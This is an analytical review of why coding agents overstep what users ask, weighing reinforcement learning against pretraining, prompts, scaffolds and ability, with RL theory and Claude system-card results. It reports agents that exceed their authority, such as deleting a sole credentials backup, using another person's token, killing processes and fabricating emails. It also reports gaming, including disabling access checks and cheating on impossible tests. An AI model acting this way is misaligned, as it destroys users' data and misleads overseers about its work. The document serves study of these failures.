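# Overeager coding agents: how much is due to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining or prompting

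## The behaviour and its possible causes

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and use the network, which lets it carry out programming work over many steps with little supervision. Since 2025 the companies that develop such agents have described cases in which an agent did more than the user asked. Researchers call this overeager behaviour, and its cause is unsettled. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score for the result. The others are the pretraining text, the wording of the request, the software around the model, and greater ability alone.

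In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casually worded request to tidy a directory of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, was a backup holding the only copy of the credentials for the production system that customers use. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files in one run, and three of the four agents destroyed the backup. The rubbish was gone too, so anyone who checked only whether the agent had finished its task would have seen a success.

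### What counts as overeager

An overeager action is one that an agent takes in pursuit of the user's goal but that the user did not authorize, either explicitly or implicitly. Implicit authorization matters because users almost never list what an agent may touch. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up implicitly authorizes it to delete a scratch file, even without naming the file.

Qu and colleagues turn this into a condition that a program can check. In slightly simplified notation, an operation op is overeager when

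op ∉ A and ( W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅ )

Here A is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. W(op) is whatever the operation changes in the environment: files, running processes, network connections or the project's version history. R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as stored keys, that the researchers fix in advance. The condition holds when the operation is outside A and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place.

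Deleting the backup meets the condition because it changes something. Another of their cases involves reading. A user asked Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, to deploy a service to a staging server. The agent found and used an old database password from a place the user had not mentioned, and the deployment worked. Qu and colleagues score completion and overreach separately, and they count this run as both.

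An agent does not meet the condition by opening an ordinary file that the task did not require, or by stating a plan that it never carries out. The word "overeager" therefore describes what an agent did, without implying zeal or any other motive in the model.

Most disputes are about which actions the user permitted. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that keeps the same definition, varies whether the user grants or denies permission, openly or by implication, or says nothing. Actions are harder to judge when the user says nothing. When two people labelled 50 runs from the earlier benchmark, they flagged 15 and 19 as overeager, while the fixed rules flagged 25. The extra flags came from one category of scenario, where a rule flagged actions that the people found defensible.

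*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses a looser standard, what a reasonable user would expect, and runs into the same difficulty. In one of its tests, the user only asks questions, and any edit counts as overstepping. A human checker disagreed with the automated judge in three cases out of ten, and each time the agent had edited only comments or documentation. A published rate of overeager actions therefore depends partly on how the researchers defined overstepping. This affects a comparison between two versions of a model less, provided the same definition is used for both.

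### Failures that look similar

An agent can also do damage because it lacks skill, for example by writing a faulty script or breaking one feature while repairing another. Such an agent tried to do what the user wanted and did it badly, whereas the agent in the cleanup example deleted exactly the files it meant to delete. The distinction is less clear when an agent misreads its situation. Lim and Neo point out that an agent that encounters a read-only file may mistake the restriction for a permissions error it should fix.

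Obedience to injected instructions has a different source from overeager behaviour, which occurs without anyone planting instructions. In an injection, an attacker plants text in a file or web page, and the agent reads it and does what the attacker wanted. The formal condition alone would not separate the two, since an injected action also lies outside A, but the clause about pursuing the user's own goal does. Qu and colleagues include compliance with injected instructions among their 24 categories of scenario, although they describe prompt injection as a separate problem.

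That clause also rules out sabotage. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaving agents, defines sabotage as corrupting evaluation, analysis or operational workflows "for self-interested purposes". Lim and Neo make the same distinction by asking whether the model acts towards the user's goals or towards goals that diverge from them. The deleted backup would look the same whether the agent was overeager or sabotaging the work. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the record of the deletion, such as the agent's written reasoning or its behaviour in situations where overstepping would not help the task.

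Reward hacking is harder to separate from overeagerness. It means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on a system for training agents, describes a typical case in which a coding agent repeatedly obtained the reference solution during training instead of working one out. Qu and colleagues treat reward hacking as separate from overeagerness because an agent can overstep even when there is no score to game. A survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), groups reward hacking with cases in which an agent breaks a constraint to hit a target, because in all of them the agent nominally meets the stated objective but violates an implicit constraint.

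Both views are partly right, because the two behaviours overlap. In another scenario from Qu and colleagues, the user reports that a test fails with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disabled the access check that the test was exercising, which both gamed the test and removed a security control without the user's permission. The behaviours overlap when a task has a measurable success criterion and the easiest way to meet it involves something the user has not authorised. The cleanup example is different, because destroying the backup did nothing to satisfy the success check. Evidence about one behaviour therefore may not apply to the other, and a training method that produces more gaming of tests need not produce more deleted backups.

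### How a coding agent is made and run

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text and code, and the result is called the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers or transcripts of agents at work. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps with tools, and training makes the sequences of actions that scored well more likely.

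*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) shows the sequence from pretraining to reinforcement learning on a small scale. The researchers had the pretrained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and a fine-tuned checkpoint of it (a copy saved during training). From that checkpoint, they trained several versions by reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 programming tasks. They kept only tasks with both successful and failed attempts, because the method relies on comparing the two.

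Scoring is easiest to see in a simpler setting, where the model takes no actions and each attempt is a single written answer. In the coding experiment of *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026), each batch held 32 problems and the model wrote eight answers to each. The procedure ran the code to score the answers, discarded any problem on which all eight had earned the same score, and shifted the model towards the higher-scoring answers on the rest. The researchers measured 19 checkpoints between the start and step 1,950. Researchers could test a series of checkpoints like this for a particular behaviour to see whether it appears or fades during training.

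The system prompt and the scaffold can also affect how the agent behaves when it is in use. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the model's tools and permissions, carries out each action the model proposes, and returns the result so that the model can propose the next one. A scaffold can ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out. Qu and colleagues switched this confirmation off for their tests, so no human could veto the deletion of the backup.

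### Five candidate causes

- Agentic reinforcement learning may teach a model to press on where it could have stopped to ask. Moonshot AI, the developer of the model Kimi K3, has speculated that training on long tasks lies behind that model's "excessive proactiveness", as Lim and Neo report.
- Pretraining may have supplied the habit already. Programmers write a great deal about clearing away old files and working round obstacles, and a base model learns to continue such text.
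- The prompt may leave the limits of the task open. When Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating what the user consented to, the overeager rate of GLM-4.6 in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.
- The scaffold may grant wide permissions, or carry out a doubtful action without asking anybody.
- Greater ability may bring an agent to more places where it can overstep. A weak agent that gives up after ten steps never finds the credentials.

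Supervised fine-tuning could also make a model overeager if the example transcripts contain that behaviour. The fairest way to measure the effect of reinforcement learning is therefore usually to compare the resulting model with the fine-tuned checkpoint it started from, since a comparison with the base model would mix the effects of both stages.

Testing the argument from ability requires two measurements. The reaching rate is the share of runs in which an agent gets to a point where it could overstep. The crossing rate is the share of those runs in which it does overstep, and it measures disposition. A better agent could overstep more often in total with the same crossing rate, because it gets to such a point in more runs.

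Reinforcement learning also changes an agent's ability, and it is not obvious whether this makes overeager actions more or less common. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 runs from the start of one training run with 420 from the end, all in the OpenHands scaffold. The average number of files the agent opened before its first edit rose from 3.45 to 6.92, which should give it more chances to come upon something sensitive. But in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training shortened the median run on one set of tasks from 150 steps to 98, which leaves fewer chances to overreach. These figures describe working habits and do not count overeager actions, but they show that reinforcement learning can change what an agent encounters as well as how it responds.

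### What "caused by reinforcement learning" means

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a disease event as something that came before it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the event would not have happened or would have happened later. Reinforcement learning caused an overeager action, under this definition, if the same model, with the same prompt and scaffold in the same situation, would not have taken the action had that training been removed or altered. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so in practice researchers have to measure the rate of overeager actions over many runs with the training and subtract the rate without it, holding everything else equal.

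The effect of removing reinforcement learning can differ from the effect of altering it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) puts two models through ordinary reinforcement learning on coding and, separately, through a version that rewards cheating, then gives them programming problems whose tests conflict with the instructions. One model cheated in 0.5% of cases after the ordinary training and 52% after the training that rewarded cheating, so nearly all of its cheating depended on what the training rewarded. The other cheated in 6.4% and 13% of cases respectively, so ordinary training already produced about half of the higher rate. The experiment measures reward hacking, so it provides little direct evidence about deleted backups. But it shows why attributing a behaviour to reinforcement learning is incomplete without specifying which training is meant and what it is compared with.

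A counterfactual of this kind also leaves much unexplained. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes the question "what if?" from the question "why does it happen?". Suppose that any one of three changes would have saved the credentials in the cleanup example: a more precise request, a confirmation step in the scaffold, or a model less inclined to delete what it did not recognize. Then the imprecise request, the missing confirmation step and the model's inclination are all causes of the same deletion.

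Shares of blame need not add up to 100%, because a case that needed two causes counts towards both. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented cancer rates. People who neither smoke nor drink have 1 case per 100,000 person-years, those who only drink have 3, those who only smoke have 4, and those who do both have 12. Among people who do both, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are due to smoking. Removing alcohol would lower it from 12 to 4, so 67% are due to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142%. Similarly, if an experiment showed that a clearer prompt prevents two thirds of overeager actions, different training might still have prevented three quarters of them.

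In *SNARE*, Qu and colleagues compare overeager rates across 20 pairings of scaffold and model. They attribute 23.1% of the variation to the interaction between scaffold and model, and the rest to each separately. These percentages add up to 100, but they describe differences between the pairings and are easy to misread as shares of responsibility for the overeager actions.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate this trap with yellow shanks, a trait in fowl that appears only when a bird has certain genes and also eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees the trait in just one concludes that it is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed concludes that diet causes it. If every model in a comparison has had agentic reinforcement learning, that training is like the first farmer's corn. It could be necessary for every overeager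 action in the data and still account for none of the variation.

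## What theory predicts about reinforcement learning and pretraining

Reinforcement learning changes a model by a simple rule. We can use this rule to predict when the training should make an agent more overeager, and how much the effect depends on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

### How one update works

Most agentic reinforcement learning now compares a model's attempts at a task with one another. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe the method, which runs as follows:

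1. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the attempt's advantage. If three of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so a pass has an advantage of +0.625 and a failure −0.375.
4. The procedure makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the actions in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

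In symbols, one attempt changes the model's parameters θ like this:

θ ← θ + η · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The term ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. A is outside the sum, so every step of an attempt gets the same credit.

Suppose an agent cannot run a test because it lacks a permission. In some attempts it changes the permission settings, fixes the bug and passes the test. The settings change then receives the same +0.625 as the bug fix. If the attempts that left the settings alone mostly failed, repeated updates will make the agent change them more often, although nobody asked it to.

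This only works for steps that help. A step that doesn't affect the score turns up about equally often in passing and failing attempts, so the increases and decreases cancel on average. Deleting the credentials in the cleanup example is such a step, because the success check covered only the rubbish, so this kind of scoring would neither encourage nor discourage it. If reinforcement learning contributed to the deletion, it must have done so through something broader, such as a readiness, rewarded in other tasks, to act on everything within reach.

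The rule also does nothing when all attempts in a group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. It also cannot credit an action that the model never tries.

### What coding tasks reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build training tasks for coding agents. They take a problem report and its fix from a public repository, return the code to an earlier state, and give the agent the report. They then run hidden tests on the resulting code.

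This set-up has no user to answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask leaves the bug in place, fails the tests, and scores no better than an agent that wrote nonsense. At work, the same question might take the user a minute to answer.

Some tasks are also broken. The most extreme are impossible tasks like those in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, whose tests contradict the request, so every honest attempt scores zero. If one attempt in eight passes by bending the rules, it is the only one with a positive advantage. Those tasks come from ImpossibleBench, whose designers changed the tests on purpose, but ordinary tasks have flaws too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 widely used repository tasks and found a wrong patch that would pass the tests for 22.4% of them. Wrong fixes passed less often in actual training attempts. A review of 873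 transcripts used to train an open coding agent judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. Those are errors in the code and need not involve overstepping, so they show only that tests reward some things they should not. Developers know about this problem, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a Xiaomi model, describes using an agent to find exploits in the training tasks, which the developers then repaired until it found no more.

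Finally, outcome rewards don't penalize side effects. According to *SNARE*, tests of task completion count a run with out-of-scope side effects as a success. Li and Shi trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to work in a command shell, with and without a penalty for destructive commands. The model trained with the penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the model trained on the outcome reward alone. Their success rates were close, at 9.7% and 12.2%, but so low that the result may not carry over to competent agents. Because the study compares two kinds of training, it also doesn't show that rewarding the outcome alone caused the violations, only that it left far more of them than training with the penalty did.

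### A worked example

Suppose an agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and it runs into a restriction, such as a file it is not allowed to edit. With probability p it works around the restriction, which completes the task 60% of the time. Otherwise it stops to ask and scores 0, because nobody answers. Its average score is therefore 0.6p.

Let p be a logistic function of one parameter, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which keeps it between 0 and 1. A change in θ then changes p at the rate p(1−p). With a learning rate of 1, training moves θ at the rate at which the average score rises with θ, which is 0.6·p(1−p). Multiplying the two gives

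dp/dt = 0.6·p²(1−p)²

and the time to get from a starting rate p₀ to 50% is

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1−p₀) + 2 ln((1−p₀)/p₀)] / 0.6

From p₀ = 2% this takes about 95 time units, and from 20% about 11. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio between the two times is meaningful. When an agent rarely tries the workaround, training has few successes to reinforce, so the behaviour spreads slowly at first.

If somebody does answer, and asking leads to success 90% of the time, the coefficient becomes 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and p falls from any starting point. The fall is also slow, taking about 170 time units to go from 20% to 2%.

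The outcome of training therefore depends on both the reward and the starting rate. The difference in score between the two options sets the direction of change and scales its speed, while the starting rate, which comes from earlier training, largely determines how common the behaviour is after a run of a given length. If two models go through the same 20 time units of training with nobody answering, one that starts at 20% ends at about 77%, and one that starts at 2% ends at about 2.6%. A researcher who saw only one of these models could conclude either that reinforcement learning was responsible for the behaviour or that it was not, depending on which model it was.

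The essay *Physics of RL* presents a more elaborate model of the same type, in which each option's success rate can improve during training and learning can carry over between environments. In this model, a behaviour that starts out rarer needs a greater variety of environments before it becomes dominant. The essay warns against taking the model's details too seriously.

Experiments with real models support the joint effect but complicate it. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical text in several formats. One model began by writing 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and reinforcement learning soon moved it almost entirely to the rarer format, which was more accurate. When they doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the starting shares stayed similar, but the less accurate format became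 dominant instead. Pretraining evidently affected the outcome in some way that the starting rate did not capture, and the worked example does not account for this.

### The case for pretraining

The worked example does not explain where the starting rate comes from, but pretraining is an obvious candidate. A programmer who repairs a function will often also correct a misspelt comment beside it or remove a file that looks dead, and the project's history records these edits as one accepted change. Forum threads about a blocked installation tend to end with somebody's workaround. When programmers stop to ask a colleague, they mostly do so in conversation, which leaves no trace in the code. A base model that has learned to continue such records could already produce the whole behaviour, and reinforcement learning would only have to make it common. The behaviour could therefore originate in pretraining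 even if its rate rises sharply during reinforcement learning.

This argument rests on an impression of the pretraining text, and it would be stronger with a count of how often programmers in that text do more than they were asked. But it fits one side of a debate about what reinforcement learning does in general.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. This measures reliability at k = 1 and what a model can do at all when k is large. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, reinforcement learning improved results at k = 1, but the starting models overtook the trained ones as k grew. On one mathematics test, the starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that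 the training made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a similar view by teaching a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles forwards, backwards or both ways, then applying reinforcement learning. Models taught both methods learned to match the method to the problem and got at least 95% right. Models taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the missing method.

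Replies to Yue and colleagues mostly qualify this conclusion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training narrows a model's range at first but can widen it if continued long enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains only where pretraining left room for them and the tasks were difficult but within the model's reach. Even the more optimistic accounts require the base model to have some initial ability. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this kind of training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

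Yue and colleagues did not test agents that act over many steps, but Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) did in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a model that learned to search for information. They gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five questions it could not solve before, and could no longer solve one. It also gained three and lost three on 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, so the net gain of four is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could do. They attribute the gain to training shifting the model among strategies it already had.

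### Amplifying and creating

Reinforcement learning could likewise amplify overeager actions that the model already took at some rate, or create ones that it never took. Most of the debate above concerns hard problems, but deleting a file or editing a test is easy, so a competent model will probably do it occasionally given enough attempts. Amplification is therefore more plausible for overeager actions than for mathematical skill.

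Showing that training created a behaviour takes many runs of the earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint oversteps in 1% of runs, 64 runs have only a 47% chance of including even one case.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a model with four billion parameters did tasks that limited how many external requests it could make. The instructions stated the limit, but exceeding it got more real work done and raised the score. Training on the task reward alone increased the share of runs with a violation from 27.1% to 75.0%, so it clearly amplified a behavior the model already had. Shen also reports violations on tasks where the model had shown none before this training. However, one such group has only nine tasks with four attempts each. A model that breaks the rule one time in five would still get through four attempts without a violation about 41% of the time, so some of the apparently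 new violations may have been present but rare before training.

Shen chose the training tasks so that the best violation always earned more than any compliant approach. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training with this incentive, but not how common the incentive is elsewhere. The incentive need not be very common to have an effect. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained it, 97.9% of runs on the request task still ended in a profitable violation after 128 updates.

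Training that amplifies an existing behaviour still causes the increase. Under the counterfactual definition, Shen's model would have stayed at 27.1% without the training, so the training accounts for the other 47.9 percentage points. The earlier stages account for the 27.1% and may also have been necessary for the rest.

### Training restraint, and passing habits on

The update does not inherently favour overstepping. When Shen subtracted a point from the score of any run with a violation, the violation rate fell to 8.3%, well below the model's starting rate. However, under the limit, the penalised model completed about as much work as the untrained one, and much less than the version that learned to ignore the limit.

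A penalty can also teach too much caution. Li and Shi found that a penalty with no reward for the outcome made the model useless, because the surest way to avoid violations is to do nothing. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) combines penalties with a reward for the outcome. Its formula puts weights of 0.60 and 0.20 on the task objective, adds 0.10 for correctly escalating a decision, and subtracts 0.75 times the severity of blocked actions and 0.12 for forbidden reads.

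Punishing workarounds may still not teach an agent to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), models that learned from negative examples never learned to ask when a request was ambiguous, which suggests that they also need to see good questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask useful questions in software tasks. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), an agent that operates phones first learns through fine-tuning when to consult the user, and is then trained with reinforcement learning that scores the state in which it leaves the phone. The worked example suggests that the agent will keep asking after this second stage only if asking still increases the reward.

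In the formal model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), an agent never fully learns restraint. After n exposures to a situation with no reward for breaking the rule, it still breaks the rule with probability α/(α + β + n), where α and β describe its initial leaning. If both equal 1, the probability is 1% after 98 exposures. Later training in a different environment can reverse the learned restraint.

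Reinforcement learning can also affect a model indirectly. Developers often fine-tune a new model on transcripts of an earlier one, and the new model can learn by imitation a habit that the earlier one learned from rewards. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning gained new ways of solving problems, unlike the models they tested after reinforcement learning. Filtering transcripts has a similar effect to a reward. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) samples a model's attempts, keeps those that succeed without violating policy, and fine-tunes the model on them. If a developer kept every success, the model would also be trained on successful attempts that violated policy.

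This weakens the comparison with the fine-tuned checkpoint, which is otherwise the fairest one. If that checkpoint was trained on transcripts from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, the baseline already includes part of the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison will then understate that effect over the model's whole history, and the missing part will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

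### A habit or a pursuit of approval

If reinforcement learning makes agents more overeager, it could do so in two ways. It could teach an agent to work around blocks out of habit, because similar steps were rewarded in similar situations. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for this view of training in general, saying that reward shapes a model's patterns of thought and need not become something the model wants. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to seek the grader's approval, so that it forms a belief about what the grader rewards and acts on it.

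*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. In ordinary use, behaviour that depends on these beliefs often looks identical to behaviour that doesn't. An agent that disables an access check to make a test pass, for example, may or may not be reward-seeking.

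Habit and the pursuit of approval predict different behavior when something about the grader changes. A habit should persist even when the agent has reason to think that the grader rewards asking, and should weaken as the situation becomes less like those in training. An agent pursuing approval would stop and ask if it thought that asking scored well. The pursuit of approval could also produce overeager actions where nothing blocks the agent, such as adding extra features that a grader might like. In the cleanup example, a habit of clearing everything away would explain the lost credentials directly, while the pursuit of approval explains them only if the agent believed that the grader wanted an empty directory.

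To test for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about the grader, then compare how the copies behave. Telling the model what the grader wants is a poor test, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. With the fine-tuning method, they found that reward-seeking trended upward on some tasks during a training run of OpenAI's o3. *Physics of RL* suggests that a wider variety of training tasks favours thinking about the reward, if such thinking gives the model some advantage and carries over to new environments better than habits specific to one environment do.

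### What each cause predicts

If vague prompts, rather than training, were the whole explanation, giving agents permission to stop should prevent most failures to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents that permission in data-analysis tasks, some of which they should have stopped because an earlier step had failed. Twelve of the 13 agents still got fewer than half of those cases right. This is only indirect evidence against the prompt as the main cause of overeager actions, because continuing an analysis after a failed step is different from exceeding one's authority.

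The table uses the reaching rate (how often an agent gets the chance to overstep) and the crossing rate (how often it oversteps when it has the chance). The causes can combine, so evidence for one does not rule out another.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic reinforcement learning | The crossing rate rises from the fine-tuned checkpoint to the end of training when overstepping pays, and falls when asking pays or violations cost points. | The crossing rate stays flat across checkpoints, or rises just as much when training penalizes violations. |
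| Pretraining | Models overstep before any reinforcement learning, and models with different pretraining text differ after identical later training. | Early checkpoints almost never overstep in a large number of runs, and changing the pretraining text makes no difference later. |
| Prompt | The same model's crossing rate drops sharply when the prompt states the limits or invites questions. | The model oversteps about as often under clear limits. |
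| Scaffold | The same model with the same prompt oversteps more under wide permissions and less when the software asks for confirmation. | Changing the permissions and confirmation steps barely alters the rate. |
| Greater ability | The reaching rate rises with ability while the crossing rate stays level. | Equally able models have very different crossing rates, or the crossing rate rises during training while ability does not. |

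## What developers and users report, model by model

Most public evidence about overeager agents in real work comes from the companies that develop them. Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and pre-release tests. System cards describe incidents that employees and early customers noticed. They also give results from tests of older and newer models on the same tasks. Readers need a rate to judge whether agents are doing something more often, because an incident shows only that an agent can do it.

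### Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it noted that the model took more initiative than its earlier models. For the rest of the year, however, Anthropic mostly measured reward hacking. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, from November, has no separate test of overeager actions. The closest test is a set of coding tasks with no solution, which the agent keeps attempting until it either reports that the task is impossible or cheats. Opus 4.5 cheated on 55% of these tasks and Opus 4.1 on 80%. When the prompt told the agent to speak up about unreasonable tasks instead of faking an answer, the rates fell to 35% for Opus 4.5 and 45% for Opus 4.1.

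Many overeager actions begin when an agent can't do what the user asked, as happens in these tasks. But an agent can fake a solution while changing only the code the user asked it to change, so the falling rate is only indirect evidence about overeagerness.

Anthropic also tested models on coding problems chosen because models up to Opus 4.1 had often cheated on them. The cheating rate fell from 14% for Opus 4.1 to 0% for Opus 4.5. But tests built from older models' failures tend to make newer models look better than they are, because a newer model may have stopped cheating in those particular ways but not in others. Opus 4.5 still cheated on more than half of the impossible tasks.

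### Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first tests of what it calls "overly agentic" actions. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, incidents during the model's development prompted the tests. Anthropic gathered hundreds of observations from employees who had been using several late checkpoints in their own work.

In one case, an employee asked an agent to submit a code change to GitHub. The agent wasn't logged in, and instead of asking the employee to log in, it used an access token it had found and knew belonged to someone else. Another agent needed to consult an internal knowledge base but had no tool for it, so it posted a question in a public channel from its user's account. A third thought that one process it had started was broken and shut down every process the user was running on that system. A fourth destroyed changes a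 user had made in a repository.

The borrowed token is the clearest overeager action of the four, because the agent had identified it as someone else's. The lost changes are harder to classify. Anthropic describes the loss as incidental to what the agent was doing, so it may have resulted from carelessness or poor skill. In the knowledge-base case, part of the cause was that the user had deliberately given the agent broad permissions. Narrower permissions might have prevented it without any change to the model.

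Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code for unreported incidents. This turned up more cases of the same kinds and nothing more serious, but Anthropic describes them only as "occasional" and gives no rate. Early customers described "surprising and sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness", which suggests that some liked the trait that bothered others.

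For one of the new tests, Anthropic wrote more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios and had Opus 4.5 grade each transcript from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including caution about destructive actions and respect for the user's intent. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on both. For example, it was more likely to check the situation before running a risky command and to warn users when their instructions would have caused data loss.

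The other test covered graphical computer use, where an agent operates a desktop through windows and buttons. Anthropic altered the environment to make each task impossible, then measured how often the agent worked around the problem without asking. Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier models. Unlike them, it kept doing so even when the system prompt discouraged it. When a user asked it to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes made up the email and sent it. When a user asked it to label an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created both the repository and the issue.

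Because every task contained an obstacle, most competent runs should have reached a point where the agent could overstep. The measured rate is therefore close to a crossing rate (how often an agent oversteps when it can), and its rise is better evidence of a change in disposition than a rising number of incidents would be. The change was uneven, however, in ways that a single score for overeagerness would hide. Opus 4.6 was more likely than Opus 4.5 to improvise a shortcut, but slightly less likely to take the obviously illegitimate ones that Anthropic had planted in the same environments. It was also more careful in coding.

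Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller release later the same month, reports that by default the model worked around impossible graphical tasks even more often than Opus 4.6. A system prompt discouraging this behaviour easily reduced it. In the coding scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.6 for avoiding destructive actions. It still deleted the credentials in the cleanup example, so a good average across a hundred scenarios does not rule out a serious mistake in another.

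Greater ability is a poor explanation for why the two models overstepped at different rates, because they scored almost the same on OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary computer tasks (72.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 72.7% for Opus 4.6). Ability could still have contributed to the earlier rise from Opus 4.5, which scored 66.3%.

New pretraining text is also an unlikely explanation, though the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic says the web data for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ends in May 2025. If the three models were trained on much the same text, their differences probably arose later in training. But a developer can change the mix of text without changing its end date, and models with the same end date can have different base models. Anthropic describes the training methods for the two 4.6 models as similar, so it isn't clear which part of the later training could have made those two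 behave differently.

The models' responses to prompts also varied with the task. On the impossible coding tasks, the discouraging prompt cut Opus 4.6's cheating from 50% to 23%, but Sonnet 4.6's only from 40% to 28%. In graphical computer use, Sonnet 4.6 responded better to such a prompt. A developer who tested only one of these settings could misjudge which model is easier to restrain.

Employees who tried Sonnet 4.6 saw incidents like those with Opus 4.6. In one, the agent searched for login tokens after a user asked it to fetch some messages. In another, it disabled a code formatting check. The worst cases were milder than with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic suggests may be because the model behaves better or because fewer people used it.

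### Mythos Preview to Opus 5

Later Claude models did much better on tests of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions on production systems, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In Claude Code sessions where testers had filled in the opening steps, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

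The fall is about thirtyfold in the first result and about twofold in the second. Starting a session partway through may make it harder by bringing the agent closer to a tempting action. The two comparisons also use different older models. The model with the 0.8% rate in one test still acted destructively about one time in five in the other, so the 0.8% alone could give the false impression that the problem was nearly gone.

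This improvement did not continue steadily in the next models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and had a similar profile to Mythos Preview. It then rated Claude Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic treats Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, so these findings apply to both. The overall comparisons cover many behaviours besides overeagerness, such as cooperating with misuse, so they are weak evidence about any one behaviour.

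Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more useful here because it separates two behaviours that the broad comparisons combine. One is reckless tool use, meaning consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to undo. Opus 5 did this significantly less than the other recent models in the comparison. The other is ignoring explicit constraints, which Opus 5 did about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5.

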